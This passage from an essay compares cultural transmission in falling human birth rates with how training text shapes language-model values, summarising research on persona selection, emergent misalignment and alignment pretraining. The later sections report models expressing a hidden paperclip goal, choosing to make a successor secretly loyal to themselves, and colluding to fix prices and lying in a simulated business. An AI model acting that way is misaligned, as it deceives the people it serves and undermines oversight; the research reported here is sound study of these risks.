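The implications for AI depend on whether the human divergence is a temporary lag or lasting, although none of these researchers makes the comparison with AI. If it is a lag, the outer optimizer was too slow for a sudden change. Developers can retrain a model in days or weeks, so they might avoid the same problem by continuing to train their systems as conditions change. If the divergence is lasting, more training may not be enough. It would work only if it corrected a system's values faster than other processes supplied new ones.

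## Do falling birth rates show cultural transmission at work?

Falling birth rates are the clearest case of people moving away from reproductive fitness, and they are recent enough to be well documented. Birth rates have also fallen at different times in groups that lived side by side. If those groups had similar incomes, laws and access to contraception but different sources of ideas, the difference in timing is evidence that ideas influenced the decline.

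The demographer Ansley Coale argued in 1973 that couples begin to limit their families only when three conditions hold. They must think of family size as something they may choose, gain from having fewer children, and know a method that works. Demographers summarise this as "ready, willing and able", though they disagree about what the first two words mean. Lesthaeghe (1990) uses "ready" for the gain and "willing" for moral acceptance, while Beach and Hanlon (2021) do the reverse in *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition*.

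The gain from having fewer children depends mainly on economic circumstances. Moral acceptance of birth control and knowledge of how to practice it can both spread from person to person. But the cultural explanation is about values, not skills, so evidence that couples learned about contraception from each other supports only part of that explanation.

### What each explanation predicts

Falling birth rates have three competing explanations. The first is that people respond to new costs and new contraceptives, which requires no social influence. The second is that they learn from their own rewards, for example when a mother of three finds a fourth baby exhausting. The third is that they acquire a norm about family size from others.

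| Observation | Response to costs and contraceptives | Learning from one's own rewards | Norms acquired from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours with similar incomes but different languages | Birth rates fall together | Birth rates fall together | Birth rates may fall at different times |
| A public argument about family size, with no change in costs | No effect | No immediate effect | A fast effect among those who hear it |
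| Children of migrants | Same family size as others in similar circumstances | Family size follows their own experience | Family size partly follows the parents' place of origin |
| Fictional families on television | No effect | No effect unless viewers find small families rewarding to watch | Viewers have fewer children |

The second account, in the middle column, is the hardest to test because praise and disapproval are rewards too. The observations in the table can distinguish the third account from the first, but they can distinguish it from the second only if learning from one's own rewards is defined to exclude what other people say and do.

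The economic account also allows opposite causes for a decline in births. Lesthaeghe notes that in classic theory rising income starts the decline, while Hector Denis in 1899 and Ester Boserup in 1985 thought a crisis could start one. If both prosperity and hardship can lead to smaller families, almost any fall in births can be matched to an economic change around the same time. Comparing groups within the same economy is therefore more informative than matching two national trends.

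### Language borders and the children of migrants

The Princeton European Fertility Project, which Coale led, was the first large attempt to map the decline. Its researchers worked from census counts and measured how far married women in each region fell short of the highest birth rate on record:

I_g = B / Σ m_j G_j

Here B is the number of births to married women, m_j is the number of married women in age group j, and G_j is the birth rate at that age among the Hutterites, who did not limit births. If a region's married women had 300 babies and Hutterite women of the same ages would have had 400, the index is 0.75. The project dated the start of a region's decline to a sustained 10 per cent fall in the index.

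The project became known for finding that the decline often followed language and regional borders more closely than economic development. Later work by Spolaore and Wacziarg similarly found that small families spread gradually from French-speaking regions to places with closer cultural and linguistic ties to France. The main weakness of this evidence is that regions that share a language often share laws, schools and trade too. Regional averages also don't show which couples began having fewer children.

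Studies of migrants' children avoid part of this problem. In *Culture: An Empirical Investigation of Beliefs, Work, and Fertility*, Fernández and Fogli (2009) studied women in the United States whose parents had come from different countries. These women faced American prices and laws, but those whose parents came from countries with higher birth rates tended to have more children. Parents also pass on money, neighbourhoods and genes, so upbringing isn't the only possible cause.

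This evidence is also limited because it concerns what parents hand down, and under the spread condition given earlier, a value that reduces family size can't spread through parents alone. Beach and Hanlon point out that most research on culture and economic behaviour, including Fernández and Fogli's, is about norms that persist. A cultural explanation of falling birth rates needs norms that change, preferably ones that spread through a channel other than parents.

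### France: an early fall in a poor country

France poses a problem for the economic account because its birth rate fell first. Blanc (2023), in *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France*, dates the start of the decline to about 1760, before the French Revolution and more than a century before any other country. In under forty years the French average fell to about three and a half children per woman, while women in England were still having almost six.

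Eighteenth-century France had few of the conditions that usually accompany small families. In 1750 its literacy rate was half that of England and Wales, and it did not reach England's 1750 income per person until 1850. Until the mid-nineteenth century, about half of all children died before the age of five, so parents weren't responding to better survival. There was no important new contraceptive either, and couples mostly relied on withdrawal, which people had known about since antiquity.

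No census covers these years, so Blanc used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted on geni.com. The sample was 31,553 people in France whose trees recorded siblings as well as direct ancestors. Small families may be missing, because people without living descendants have nobody to research them. Blanc compared the trees with censuses and parish data where these exist, and found correlations well above 90 per cent. English family trees also closely matched the English birth series. This suggests that the bias is small, though the check is indirect for the French decline, because France has no representative series for the years when it began.

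Blanc argues that birth rates fell because the Catholic Church lost influence. After the sixteenth century, the Church taught more insistently that marriage was for having children and that withdrawal was a sin. In the eighteenth century, the wording of wills in Provence became markedly more secular. To measure the Church's influence across the whole country, Blanc uses the share of clergy in each area who refused to swear loyalty to the revolutionary state in 1791. Refusal was common where religion stayed strong, and the share correlates well with records of Easter attendance from 1966.

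Birth rates began to fall more than a century earlier in regions that had become secular than in those that had not. The difference between secular Provence and Catholic Brittany was as large as the difference between France and England. Blanc also found that the clergy measure was not associated with family size before 1760 but was positively associated with it afterwards. This makes a permanent difference between the regions, such as soil quality, a less likely explanation, because it would probably have shown up in both periods.

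He then compared people who were born in the same district but whose parents were born in different districts. Those whose parents came from districts with more refractory clergy, as the refusers were called, had larger families. As in Fernández and Fogli's study, parents could have passed on something other than religious norms, but large genetic differences between French districts seem unlikely.

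The main weakness is that secularisation was not randomly assigned. The clergy measure also dates from thirty years after the decline began, so it records where religion had survived and can't show which change came first. *Modernization Before Industrialization*, an early version of Blanc's paper, attributed "the bulk of the decline" to secularisation. Blanc (2026) still says that secularisation accounts for how early the decline was, but calls the statistical result an association.

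Even if Blanc is right, the French case doesn't quite fit the cultural explanation. The association was stronger in densely populated places, and Blanc infers that weaker religious rules let couples have the number of children they already wanted, which was lower in more developed areas. In that case, a transmitted norm had been keeping people's behavior closer to maximizing fitness, and they diverged further as the norm weakened. The desire for a smaller family may have come from something other than cultural transmission.

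### The trial of 1877

In England and Wales, the birth rate began to fall sharply in 1877, in every region and in both town and country. Schooling and wages rarely change that suddenly, and Beach and Hanlon think a trial triggered the decline.

Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant, two secularist campaigners, had republished *The Fruits of Philosophy*, an 1832 book by an American doctor. It argued that couples had a moral right to choose their family size and described rudimentary contraception. Bradlaugh and Besant wanted to test the censorship laws, so they told the police when and where they would sell it. About 20,000 people are said to have turned up for the first hearing. A jury convicted them in June, but they won an appeal on a technicality the next year. By then, newspapers that had never mentioned the subject had printed long reports on whether limiting births was immoral.

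Beach and Hanlon first looked outside Britain, at places where people of British descent lived among others. Their best evidence comes from Canada. Across 98 counties in Ontario and Quebec, they estimate that the birth rate in a county of entirely British origin would have fallen by 12 to 13 per cent after 1877, relative to one of entirely French origin. Canada's English-language newspapers covered the trial, but Beach and Hanlon found no report of it in the French-language press, which did cover Bradlaugh a few years later when he refused to take the parliamentary oath.

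They also used individual records from the 1881 census to compare women in the same county, allowing for age and the household's occupation. Relative to their neighbours, women of British origin had about 5 fewer births a year per 1,000 women than in the years before, a fall of 4 per cent. This is much smaller than the difference between counties. One reason may be that English-speaking women influenced their French-speaking neighbours, which would shrink the gap within a county. Another is that the individual data leave out children who lived with relatives or in orphanages.

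After 1877, married women in the United States with two British-born parents had about 3 fewer births per 1,000 than the daughters of other European immigrants. In South African districts with more people of British origin, births also fell relative to other districts, but that result depends somewhat on how the districts are weighted.

None of these comparisons shows that the trial was responsible, so Beach and Hanlon used local newspapers in England and Wales to test its effect. They took 98 districts and compared those where a newspaper opened in 1875–77, in time to cover the trial, with those where one opened in 1878–80. For each newspaper that opened in time, the birth rate fell by an additional 2.7 births per 1,000 women of childbearing age, about 2 per cent of the pre-trial rate of roughly 140. When they repeated the comparison with other years in place of 1877, newspaper openings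 made a clear difference only around the time of the trial.

One weakness of the design is that districts in the first group already had more newspapers. The analysis adjusts for this, but those districts may also have differed in other ways. By 1883–87 the effect is also slightly smaller and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Beach and Hanlon suggest that the new attitudes had reached the other districts by then, which is plausible but would be hard to tell apart from the effect wearing off.

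What people learned is also uncertain. Newspaper coverage was about morality and did not describe contraception, but pamphlets did, and one historian estimates that people in England bought about a million tracts on family planning between 1876 and 1891. Some couples may already have wanted fewer children and learned only how to avoid having them. Marriage rates also fell by about 2 per cent in the more exposed districts, but later marriage could explain at most 30 to 40 per cent of the effect on births, most of which came from couples who were already married.

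The change happened too fast for learning from one's own rewards to explain it well. A couple who read about the trial in June and had no baby the next spring had not had time to find out what a smaller family was like, so they must have been acting on what they had read or heard, or on a wish they already had.

### Soap operas in Brazil

Brazil's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have at current birth rates, fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991. The government never adopted a policy of population control, and for a time even advertising contraceptives was illegal. Over roughly the same period, the share of households with a television rose from 8 to 81 per cent.

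Most Brazilian television viewers watched the evening soap operas, called novelas, of a single network, Rede Globo. For *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2008), La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea coded the plots of 115 novelas from 1965 to 1999. Among leading female characters under 50, 72 per cent had no children and 21 per cent had one. The novelas didn't campaign for family planning. A typical plot follows four or five families, and larger families would mean too many characters to keep track of.

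This is close to an ideal case for the cultural explanation. Scriptwriters who had no interest in how many grandchildren their viewers had showed tens of millions of people a model of family life. That model featured small families partly for reasons unrelated to whether small families were good for anyone.

Globo's signal reached different places in different years: 4 of 3,659 areas in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. La Ferrara and colleagues compared births before and after it arrived, in a model of this form:

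births_at = β Globo_at + γ X_at + area_a + year_t + error

The subscripts a and t are area and year. Globo_at is 1 if the area has the signal and 0 if not, and X_at contains measured local conditions such as wealth, schooling and the number of doctors and nurses. area_a accounts for whatever stays constant in an area, and year_t accounts for whatever changes throughout Brazil at the same time. The number of interest is β, the change associated with the signal.

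In the census data for whole areas, β is −0.03 live births per woman. In a second analysis, with 2.1 million yearly observations of individual women, the signal lowered the chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.0055, from an average of 0.094. That reduction of about 6 per cent is as large as the effect of two more years of schooling for the woman. The change came mainly from older women, who stopped having children earlier, and there was no clear effect among women under 25.

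The main reason to doubt that Globo lowered birth rates is that it may have gone first to places where they were about to fall anyway. It did reach richer areas first. But licences went largely to political allies of the government, birth rates did not fall before the signal arrived, and getting the signal in a later year did not predict current births.

Other results suggest that the stories mattered, and not just having a television. The signal of SBT, a rival network that relied on imported programmes, had no detectable effect. Globo's effect was stronger for women whose age was within four years of a current heroine's. Parents also copied names from the novelas. In areas with Globo's signal, a leading character's name was among the twenty most popular names for babies 33 per cent of the time, against 8.5 per cent elsewhere. Only 47 areas in that comparison lacked the signal, and La Ferrara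 and colleagues call the evidence on content suggestive.

The effect is real on this evidence, but small compared with the whole decline. Between 1970 and 1991 the average number of live births per woman in these areas fell by 0.62. Globo's signal accounts for about 4 per cent of that fall, allowing for the areas it hadn't reached.

### A television effect that critics rejected

A similar American result shows how easily such a study can go wrong. *16 and Pregnant*, an MTV reality series that followed teenagers through pregnancy and the first months with a baby, began in 2009, when births to American teenagers were already falling quickly. In *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, Kearney and Levine (2015) estimated that the series had reduced teenage births by 4.3 per cent.

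The programme started everywhere on the same day, so no region could serve as a control group. Kearney and Levine therefore compared television markets where teenagers had watched more MTV before the series began, and were presumably more likely to see it, with markets where they had watched less. Births fell faster where teenagers had watched more. They also found that people searched and posted online about birth control more when episodes aired.

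In *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2020) re-analysed the data. The original method works only if births in the heavy-viewing and light-viewing markets would have followed parallel paths without the programme. But the markets differed in ethnic composition and unemployment, and places that differ in these ways may have different trends in teenage births. When they allowed for this, the effect disappeared. They also found an apparent effect in years before the programme existed.

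The critics' second test is the more damaging because it found an apparent effect on births before anyone had seen the programme. Kearney and Levine defended their analysis in a reply, but the estimate is too fragile to rely on here. Viewers may still have learned something. The search data could be right even if the estimate for births is wrong, because looking up contraception is a much smaller step than changing one's behaviour.

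The Brazilian and British studies pass the test that the American study failed. La Ferrara and colleagues found no decline before Globo arrived, and Beach and Hanlon found no comparable effect of new newspapers in earlier years. Both studies had a source of variation that the American study lacked, because Globo reached different areas in different years and newspapers happened to open just before or just after the trial.

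The American problem is more severe for claims about the most recent fall in birth rates. Smartphones and social media spread through many countries within a few years, to nearly everyone of childbearing age. If birth rates fell at the same time, new norms could explain it, but so could higher rents, fewer marriages or less time spent with other people. Comparing heavy and light users wouldn't identify the cause, because people choose how much to use their phones.

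### Income, schooling and contraception

The Brazilian data also contain good evidence for the economic account. La Ferrara and colleagues built a wealth index from items such as piped water, electricity and refrigerators. In the same model that gives −0.03 for the Globo signal, a one-standard-deviation difference in wealth, a typical gap between areas, goes with 0.23 fewer births per woman, which is more than seven times as large. This figure isn't a clean estimate of wealth's effect, because areas that grow richer also change in other ways, and having fewer children may itself leave families with more money.

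The evidence on schooling is less consistent. Among individual women, each extra year of schooling is associated with a 0.003 lower chance of giving birth in a given year, so eight extra years are associated with a chance 0.024 lower, about a quarter of the average. But across areas, the schooling of household heads makes almost no difference after controlling for other conditions. La Ferrara and colleagues cite earlier work by Lam and Duryea in which rising education could explain a large share of Brazil's decline in birth rates. They add that neither education nor any other factor demographers have examined accounts for the pace of the decline across time and place.

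Many Brazilian women were sterilised, often during a caesarean birth, and more took the pill. Without these methods, the birth rate would probably have fallen more slowly. But France's early decline shows that couples can reduce births a great deal with withdrawal alone, and Beach and Hanlon report that most researchers think contraceptive methods in Britain changed little during its decline. New methods therefore aren't necessary for birth rates to fall, though they make it much easier for couples who want two children to stop at two.

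The timing across Europe also supports common economic causes. Birth rates in most western European countries began to fall in the second half of the nineteenth century, when education was becoming more valuable. Economists describe the choice parents faced as a trade-off between quantity and quality. As schooling pays better, parents gain more from educating two children well than from raising six. Countries with very different religions and newspapers made the same choice. Transmitted norms alone could explain this only if the same norm had succeeded nearly everywhere.

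In the published version, Beach and Hanlon (2023) call culture a "complementary driver" that acts alongside these causes. They think Victorian couples already had strong economic reasons to have fewer children, but rigid norms kept them from doing so until the trial. Birth rates began to fall in France about a century before Britain, and in Germany decades after Britain, so norms may be able to delay a decline for a long time.

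### How much of the fall can transmission carry?

If Coale's three conditions are all necessary, the question has no single answer. Suppose that couples have three children if the new norm is in place and incentives favour small families, and six otherwise. Without the new norm, family size would not fall, so the norm explains the whole decline. By the same reasoning, so do the incentives. The two shares add up to 200 per cent, and an economist who attributes the whole decline to incentives and an anthropologist who attributes it to the norm can both be right.

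The table compares the measured effects of transmission with a complete decline in birth rates, taken as a fall from six children to two, or 67 per cent. It divides each effect by 67 per cent. This calculation is only a rough guide and does not come from the studies.

| Comparison | Reduction in births | Share of a complete decline |
|---|---|---|
| England: one more local newspaper in time for the trial | about 2% | about 3% |
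| Canada: British and French origin, same county | about 4% | about 6% |
| Brazil: areas with and without Globo's signal, individual data | about 6% | about 9% |
| Canada: counties of British and French origin | 12–13% | about 19% |

These figures probably understate the effect of transmission. Each study measures one channel or one event, but people also hear about family life from friends, teachers, doctors and priests. The comparison groups weren't isolated either. People in English districts without a new paper still heard about the trial, and Brazilians without the signal could hear about the novelas from people who had it.

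The year term in the Brazilian model absorbs even more. If the whole country came to admire small families in the 1980s, that change would appear in year_t and not in β, as would a nationwide rise in the cost of raising children. The method can establish that transmission happened because it discards everything that changed for everyone at once, but those discarded changes may account for most of the decline.

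The measured channels therefore account for roughly 3 to 19 per cent of a complete decline, and the true contribution is probably larger by an unknown amount. The evidence that norms affected the timing of the decline is stronger. They seem to have brought it forward or delayed it by decades in Britain and Canada, and perhaps by a century in France. But the cultural explanation is that people diverge from maximising their fitness mainly because values spread between them. Birth rates are compatible with that stronger claim but don't establish it. In France and Britain, the best interpretation is that a change of norms let people act on a desire for smaller families that other causes had created.

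Transmission may also work through the reward learning that shard theory describes. In a focus group that La Ferrara and colleagues cite, Brazilian women used photographs and drawings to portray television families as small, rich and happy, and ordinary families as poor and unhappy, with more children. A viewer who repeatedly sees small families alongside money and happiness could come to want one, in the way that Rigoli and Lennon's rats came to want a visual cue that had appeared with sugar water. Or she might simply want what an admired character has, as the children did in the experiment with plastic discs. Globo's effect was stronger in years after a heroine had risen in society, which fits either mechanism, and census records of how many children women had can't show which one led them to stop.

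## What plays the part of culture when an AI system is trained?

Brazil's scriptwriters unintentionally changed how many children their viewers had. The people whose writing ends up in a training corpus may affect language models in a similar way, since nearly all of them wrote for human readers without considering how a model would behave. This makes the corpus an obvious counterpart to culture. Whether it is the right one depends on which parts of AI training correspond to evolution and which to learning within a lifetime, and researchers disagree about that.

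### Matching the processes

Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of gradient descent with natural selection leaves culture without a counterpart.

Pope compares gradient descent to learning within a lifetime. In this comparison, genetic evolution corresponds to the search for a good architecture (the overall design of the network) and good training settings, and culture corresponds to the training data.

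Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, goes back to comparing gradient descent to evolution. He compares human learning to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt while its parameters stay the same. He points out that pretraining takes far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and that training a network on one skill can suddenly ruin another. People don't learn this way. They can learn from an explanation or a few examples, as can a model given them in its prompt.

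The table sets out the three comparisons. The last column is an inference from each comparison. The culture entry in Buckman's row is also an inference, since he doesn't discuss culture.

| Comparison | Genetic evolution | Within-lifetime learning | Culture | Where unintended goals would come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Gradient descent | Planning and learning by the trained network | No counterpart | Goals that fit the objective in training and depart from it elsewhere |
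| Pope | Search for architectures and training settings | Gradient descent | The training corpus | The corpus, and the feedback in post-training |
| Buckman | Gradient descent | Learning from the prompt during use | Text that people or other systems put in the prompt | Tendencies left over from pretraining, and ideas in the prompt |

In Pope's comparison, very little of AI training corresponds to evolution. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and Pope doubts that all the tuning combined used as much as the final training run. So AI training has no equivalent of the long period in which selection gave people a taste for sweetness or an enjoyment of babies. A network normally starts from random numbers, so it has no inborn tastes that could pull what it learns back towards an original goal.

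The corpus also reaches the learner differently from culture. A child meets people a few at a time over many years, chooses some of them to copy, and gets approval or disapproval along the way. A pretraining corpus is complete before training starts, and nothing the model produces during pretraining changes the text it sees next. For a value to get into a model, people must write it down and keep it online, and then a developer must include the text. The first step resembles cultural selection. The second is more like setting a school curriculum, although no one has read all the text in the corpus.

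Buckman raises an objection to his own comparison. Large language models already have more parameters than human DNA has room for, and a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 0.75 gigabytes at 2 bits per letter, while a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. One reader replied that the part of a model that matters is probably much smaller than its parameter count suggests.

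A second difficulty is that whatever a model learns from a prompt is lost after the conversation unless someone saves the text, much as what most animals learn is lost when they die.

The choice between these comparisons matters because a process with two levels can behave differently from either level alone. A reviewer of *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* describes a model in which networks' starting weights are selected by how well the networks perform after a period of learning. These networks learn very differently from networks trained by gradient descent alone or by a genetic algorithm alone.

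The most useful test of the cultural explanation is to keep the learner the same and change only the training text. If the learner's values then change, the training text does at least part of what culture does for people, whichever comparison is best overall.

### From predicting text to having a character

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues, by comparison with human evolution, that this doesn't mean the model works through a problem by thinking about which token is likely to come next.

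Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explain in *The Persona Selection Model* how prediction could lead to values. In one of their examples, a story that a pretrained Claude model helped to write, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model has to keep track of what Linda and David want. The same applies to a politician's speech or an argument on a forum. Pretraining therefore produces something like an author who can write many characters with different values.

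Post-training makes one character, the Assistant, the default. Marks and his co-authors treat each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like. One can write this with Bayes' rule:

P(character | response) ∝ P(response | character) × P(character)

Suppose the Assistant is conscientious with probability 0.95 and malicious with probability 0.05. A malicious programmer hides a security flaw in half of their code, and a conscientious one leaves such a flaw in one program out of a hundred. If the Assistant's code contains a hidden flaw, the probability that it is malicious rises to

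(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.72

These figures are made up, and a single example has a much smaller effect in real training. But the calculation shows how narrow training can have broad effects. In experiments on emergent misalignment, models that learned to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, presumably because a conscientious programmer would also write it if asked.

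Descriptions of a character can also change how a model behaves. Researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. If this happens more generally, what people write about AI could affect how AI systems behave.

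Some of what assistants write clearly comes from the corpus. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that post-training encouraged this goal, which is common in stories of AI takeover. The researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the test can't show that the model had one, but it suggests that when a prompt calls for such a goal, the content comes from the corpus.

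Evidence also comes from inside models. Researchers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that becomes stronger with emergent misalignment and also appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Marks and his co-authors warn that current methods may find such reused patterns more easily than patterns that first appear in post-training, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

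They are also unsure whether the Assistant's character explains everything an AI assistant does. The underlying model might have aims of its own and play the Assistant only when doing so furthers those aims. They would not have to resemble anything in the corpus, and the original argument about gradient descent would still apply to them.

Some researchers doubt that language models represent people at all. *What Do LLMs Model?* (2025) describes the possibility that a language model models a collection of text without having or modelling the capacities that produced it. Such a model could still reproduce the opinions in that text, but asking what one of the writers would do would be a less reliable way to predict its behaviour in an unfamiliar situation.

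### The same learner with different reading

Training otherwise identical models on different text is similar to raising identical twins with different teachers to see what they come to value, an experiment researchers can't run on people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models and varied only the text about AI in their training data.

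The researchers trained the first model on 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality material. For the second, they removed most text about AI. For the third and fourth, they added documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. These documents included imitation news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. Other language models wrote them, so the experiment is also relevant to what happens when models learn from each other's text.

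The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. For 2,671 questions, the extra documents described similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers before post-training.

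| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most AI text removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 |

Tice and colleagues asked each question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always chose the first answer would score 50 per cent. The model trained on ordinary text chose the aligned answers only slightly more often than the misaligned ones. Training on documents about badly behaved AIs removed that difference on the questions that matched the documents and had no effect on the others. Each condition had only one training run, so the rise in misaligned answers from 45 to 51 per cent could be partly chance.

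Documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, which extended to questions with no matching documents. This is strong evidence that text can change which action a model selects, at least in models of this size.

Removing text about AI also had a clear effect. This is the most informative result about ordinary culture, because the text was already on the web. But the filter, which flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, removed discussion of AI in general as well as stories about evil machines, so the result can't show that the negative portrayals caused the effect.

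### How much survives post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training. They were trained on 2.15 million example conversations, 150,000 of them about safety, and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned answer 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on extra documents about well-behaved AIs. The gap between them shrank from 36 percentage points to 25, so roughly 70 per cent of it remained, although the comparison is inexact because the instructions changed.

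The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and his co-authors suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, a corpus full of bad examples doesn't necessarily lead to a worse assistant. The documents about well-behaved AIs also often described an AI considering the bad option and deciding against it.

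The timing of the documents mattered as well. When the good examples were added only in a short stage at the end of pretraining, 15.2 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned after post-training, compared with 13.2 per cent when they were included throughout. The short stage used only about a tenth as many extra tokens. So how often a value appears in a corpus is a poor guide to how strongly it will influence the model, and developers can offset much of what a model has already read without starting again.

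The main limitation is that choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well on a long task with real tools, which these models are too small to attempt. Commercial developers use more intensive post-training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and Tice and colleagues didn't test whether the effect persists after such training. The documents about well-behaved AIs didn't prevent emergent misalignment, and they lowered average scores on tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

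### Models from different languages

Text about AI is a small part of culture. If training text passes on values more generally, models trained on text from different societies should have values that differ in the same ways those societies' values do.

In *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with a Chinese model, which they identify as Baidu's ERNIE Bot. They asked both models 200 questions about individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power). One question was whether an employee should put a groundbreaking personal project ahead of the team's deadline. On individualism, where positive scores mean more individualist, GPT-4 scored 1.21 and the Chinese model −0.89. On power distance, GPT-4 scored −1.05 and the Chinese model 0.76. Each model's scores were closer to survey results from the country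 where it was developed.

This is what the cultural explanation predicts, but the comparison isn't controlled. The two companies used different architectures and post-training, and each had its own reasons to prefer certain answers about authority. Any of these differences could produce the same gap even if the corpora were identical. The result is also hard to check because the method description mentions ERNIE Bot only as an example of the kind of Chinese model used.

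They also put each question to each model only once, which is a problem because answers can depend on wording. In her doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) asked Google's early model LaMDA how important family was, how unimportant it was, and whether it was not important. The questions were nearly equivalent, but the answers diverged. She also tested an early version of GPT-3 with texts in several languages, and the model sometimes altered or even reversed the values they expressed. She calls this evidence exploratory, and developers have changed models and training methods a great deal since.

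A better experiment would follow the design of *Alignment Pretraining*. Researchers would train the same architecture once on Chinese text and once on English text, give both models identical post-training, and ask them each question in many forms. This would be expensive but possible, since each training run would take around 20,000 hours of processor time, as the 6.9-billion-parameter models did.

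### Acquired preferences

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees that language models take their values from human text, but he finds this reassuring. He starts from Donald Campbell's concept of a vicarious selector, a mechanism inside an organism, such as the dislike of bitter tastes, that selects in place of natural selection and before it acts. Evolution has built up many such selectors, which work alongside each other and never combine into a single measure of value. In humans, learned beliefs and social norms add more.

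Language models have no body to maintain and no ancestors that competed for food, so in Heylighen's terms they have "acquired preferences", not "inherent values". They are selected for usefulness, because people keep the technologies that serve them. He therefore expects models to flatter their users rather than seek control over them. He also expects models to be ethical by default, because they continue text the way people would. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will add something like "morally wrong".

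Heylighen's account of where the values come from fits the cultural explanation well, but his reassuring conclusion follows less easily. People also write about ambition, revenge and conquest, and a model could acquire a tendency to seek power from those texts even if it had no ancestors that needed one. He would probably answer that an imitated drive has no force of its own and lasts only as long as the prompt that triggers it. But a tendency can do harm even if a prompt triggers it. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, when told to maximise profits in a simulated business, colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Heylighen accepts that models may use unethical means to reach a user's goal, and relies on better safeguards to prevent this.

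The claim that models are ethical by default is also too general. Almost all writers condemn murder, but they have given AI characters a bad reputation. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned answer in 40 to 45 per cent of cases, though most of the people who wrote that text would presumably have disapproved of that choice.

### Models as cultural technologies

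A different view is that looking for a model's own values is a mistake. Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans argued in 2025 that large models are best understood as cultural and social technologies rather than humanlike minds. A model would then be more like a library that can answer questions.

Evans develops this view in Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*. The three researchers care about how well a model captures patterns across a whole population. They don't require it to think as a person does, and they describe the evidence on whether it does as mixed. Researchers have used a model trained on text from an earlier period to simulate political partisans, and it forecast the arguments that real partisans made in later crises. But Guilbeault and colleagues also think models are becoming harder to use in this way, because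 they are now part of the culture they are supposed to describe.

This view can be combined with the idea that a model writes characters, since a technology for passing on culture could do so partly by producing characters for people to talk to. When it comes to unintended goals, the character view raises the question of what goals the Assistant has, while the technology view raises the question of whose values the system passes on to millions of users and how it changes those values in the process. A model could do serious harm through the values it passes on without having any goals.

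Brinkmann and colleagues (2023) made a related argument, under the name machine culture, that machines now affect variation, transmission and selection, the three parts of cultural evolution. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, added variation by playing a move that human players found highly unconventional, which helped it beat the champion Lee Sedol. Chatbots transmit knowledge when they answer questions, and recommendation systems select among variants when they determine which posts people see.

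People also select among the machines' outputs. Han and colleagues suggest studying post-training with human feedback as cultural selection on AI, because the kinds of answers raters prefer become more common. In the Price equation, the raters affect the selection term, and any changes the model makes to what it learns belong in the transmission term.

If this is right, the corpus is only the part of culture that existed before training. Han and his co-authors describe a loop in which people produce the data for AI systems, the systems change how people behave, and the changed behaviour goes into later datasets. These datasets can also include text the systems wrote.

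## What happens to values when models train on text written by earlier models?

Recursive training means training a model on text that earlier models wrote, in whole or in part. Values can then pass from one model to the next, and can change along the way.

Values can change through drift, bias and selection. Drift occurs when a view spreads or disappears by chance because each model learns from a limited sample of text. It has no preferred direction, so its effects on the average view cancel out across many separate lines of models, but not within a single line. Bias is a consistent difference between the text a model learns from and the text it writes. Selection occurs when people or automatic filters keep some of what models write and discard the rest.

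### How much of the web do models write?

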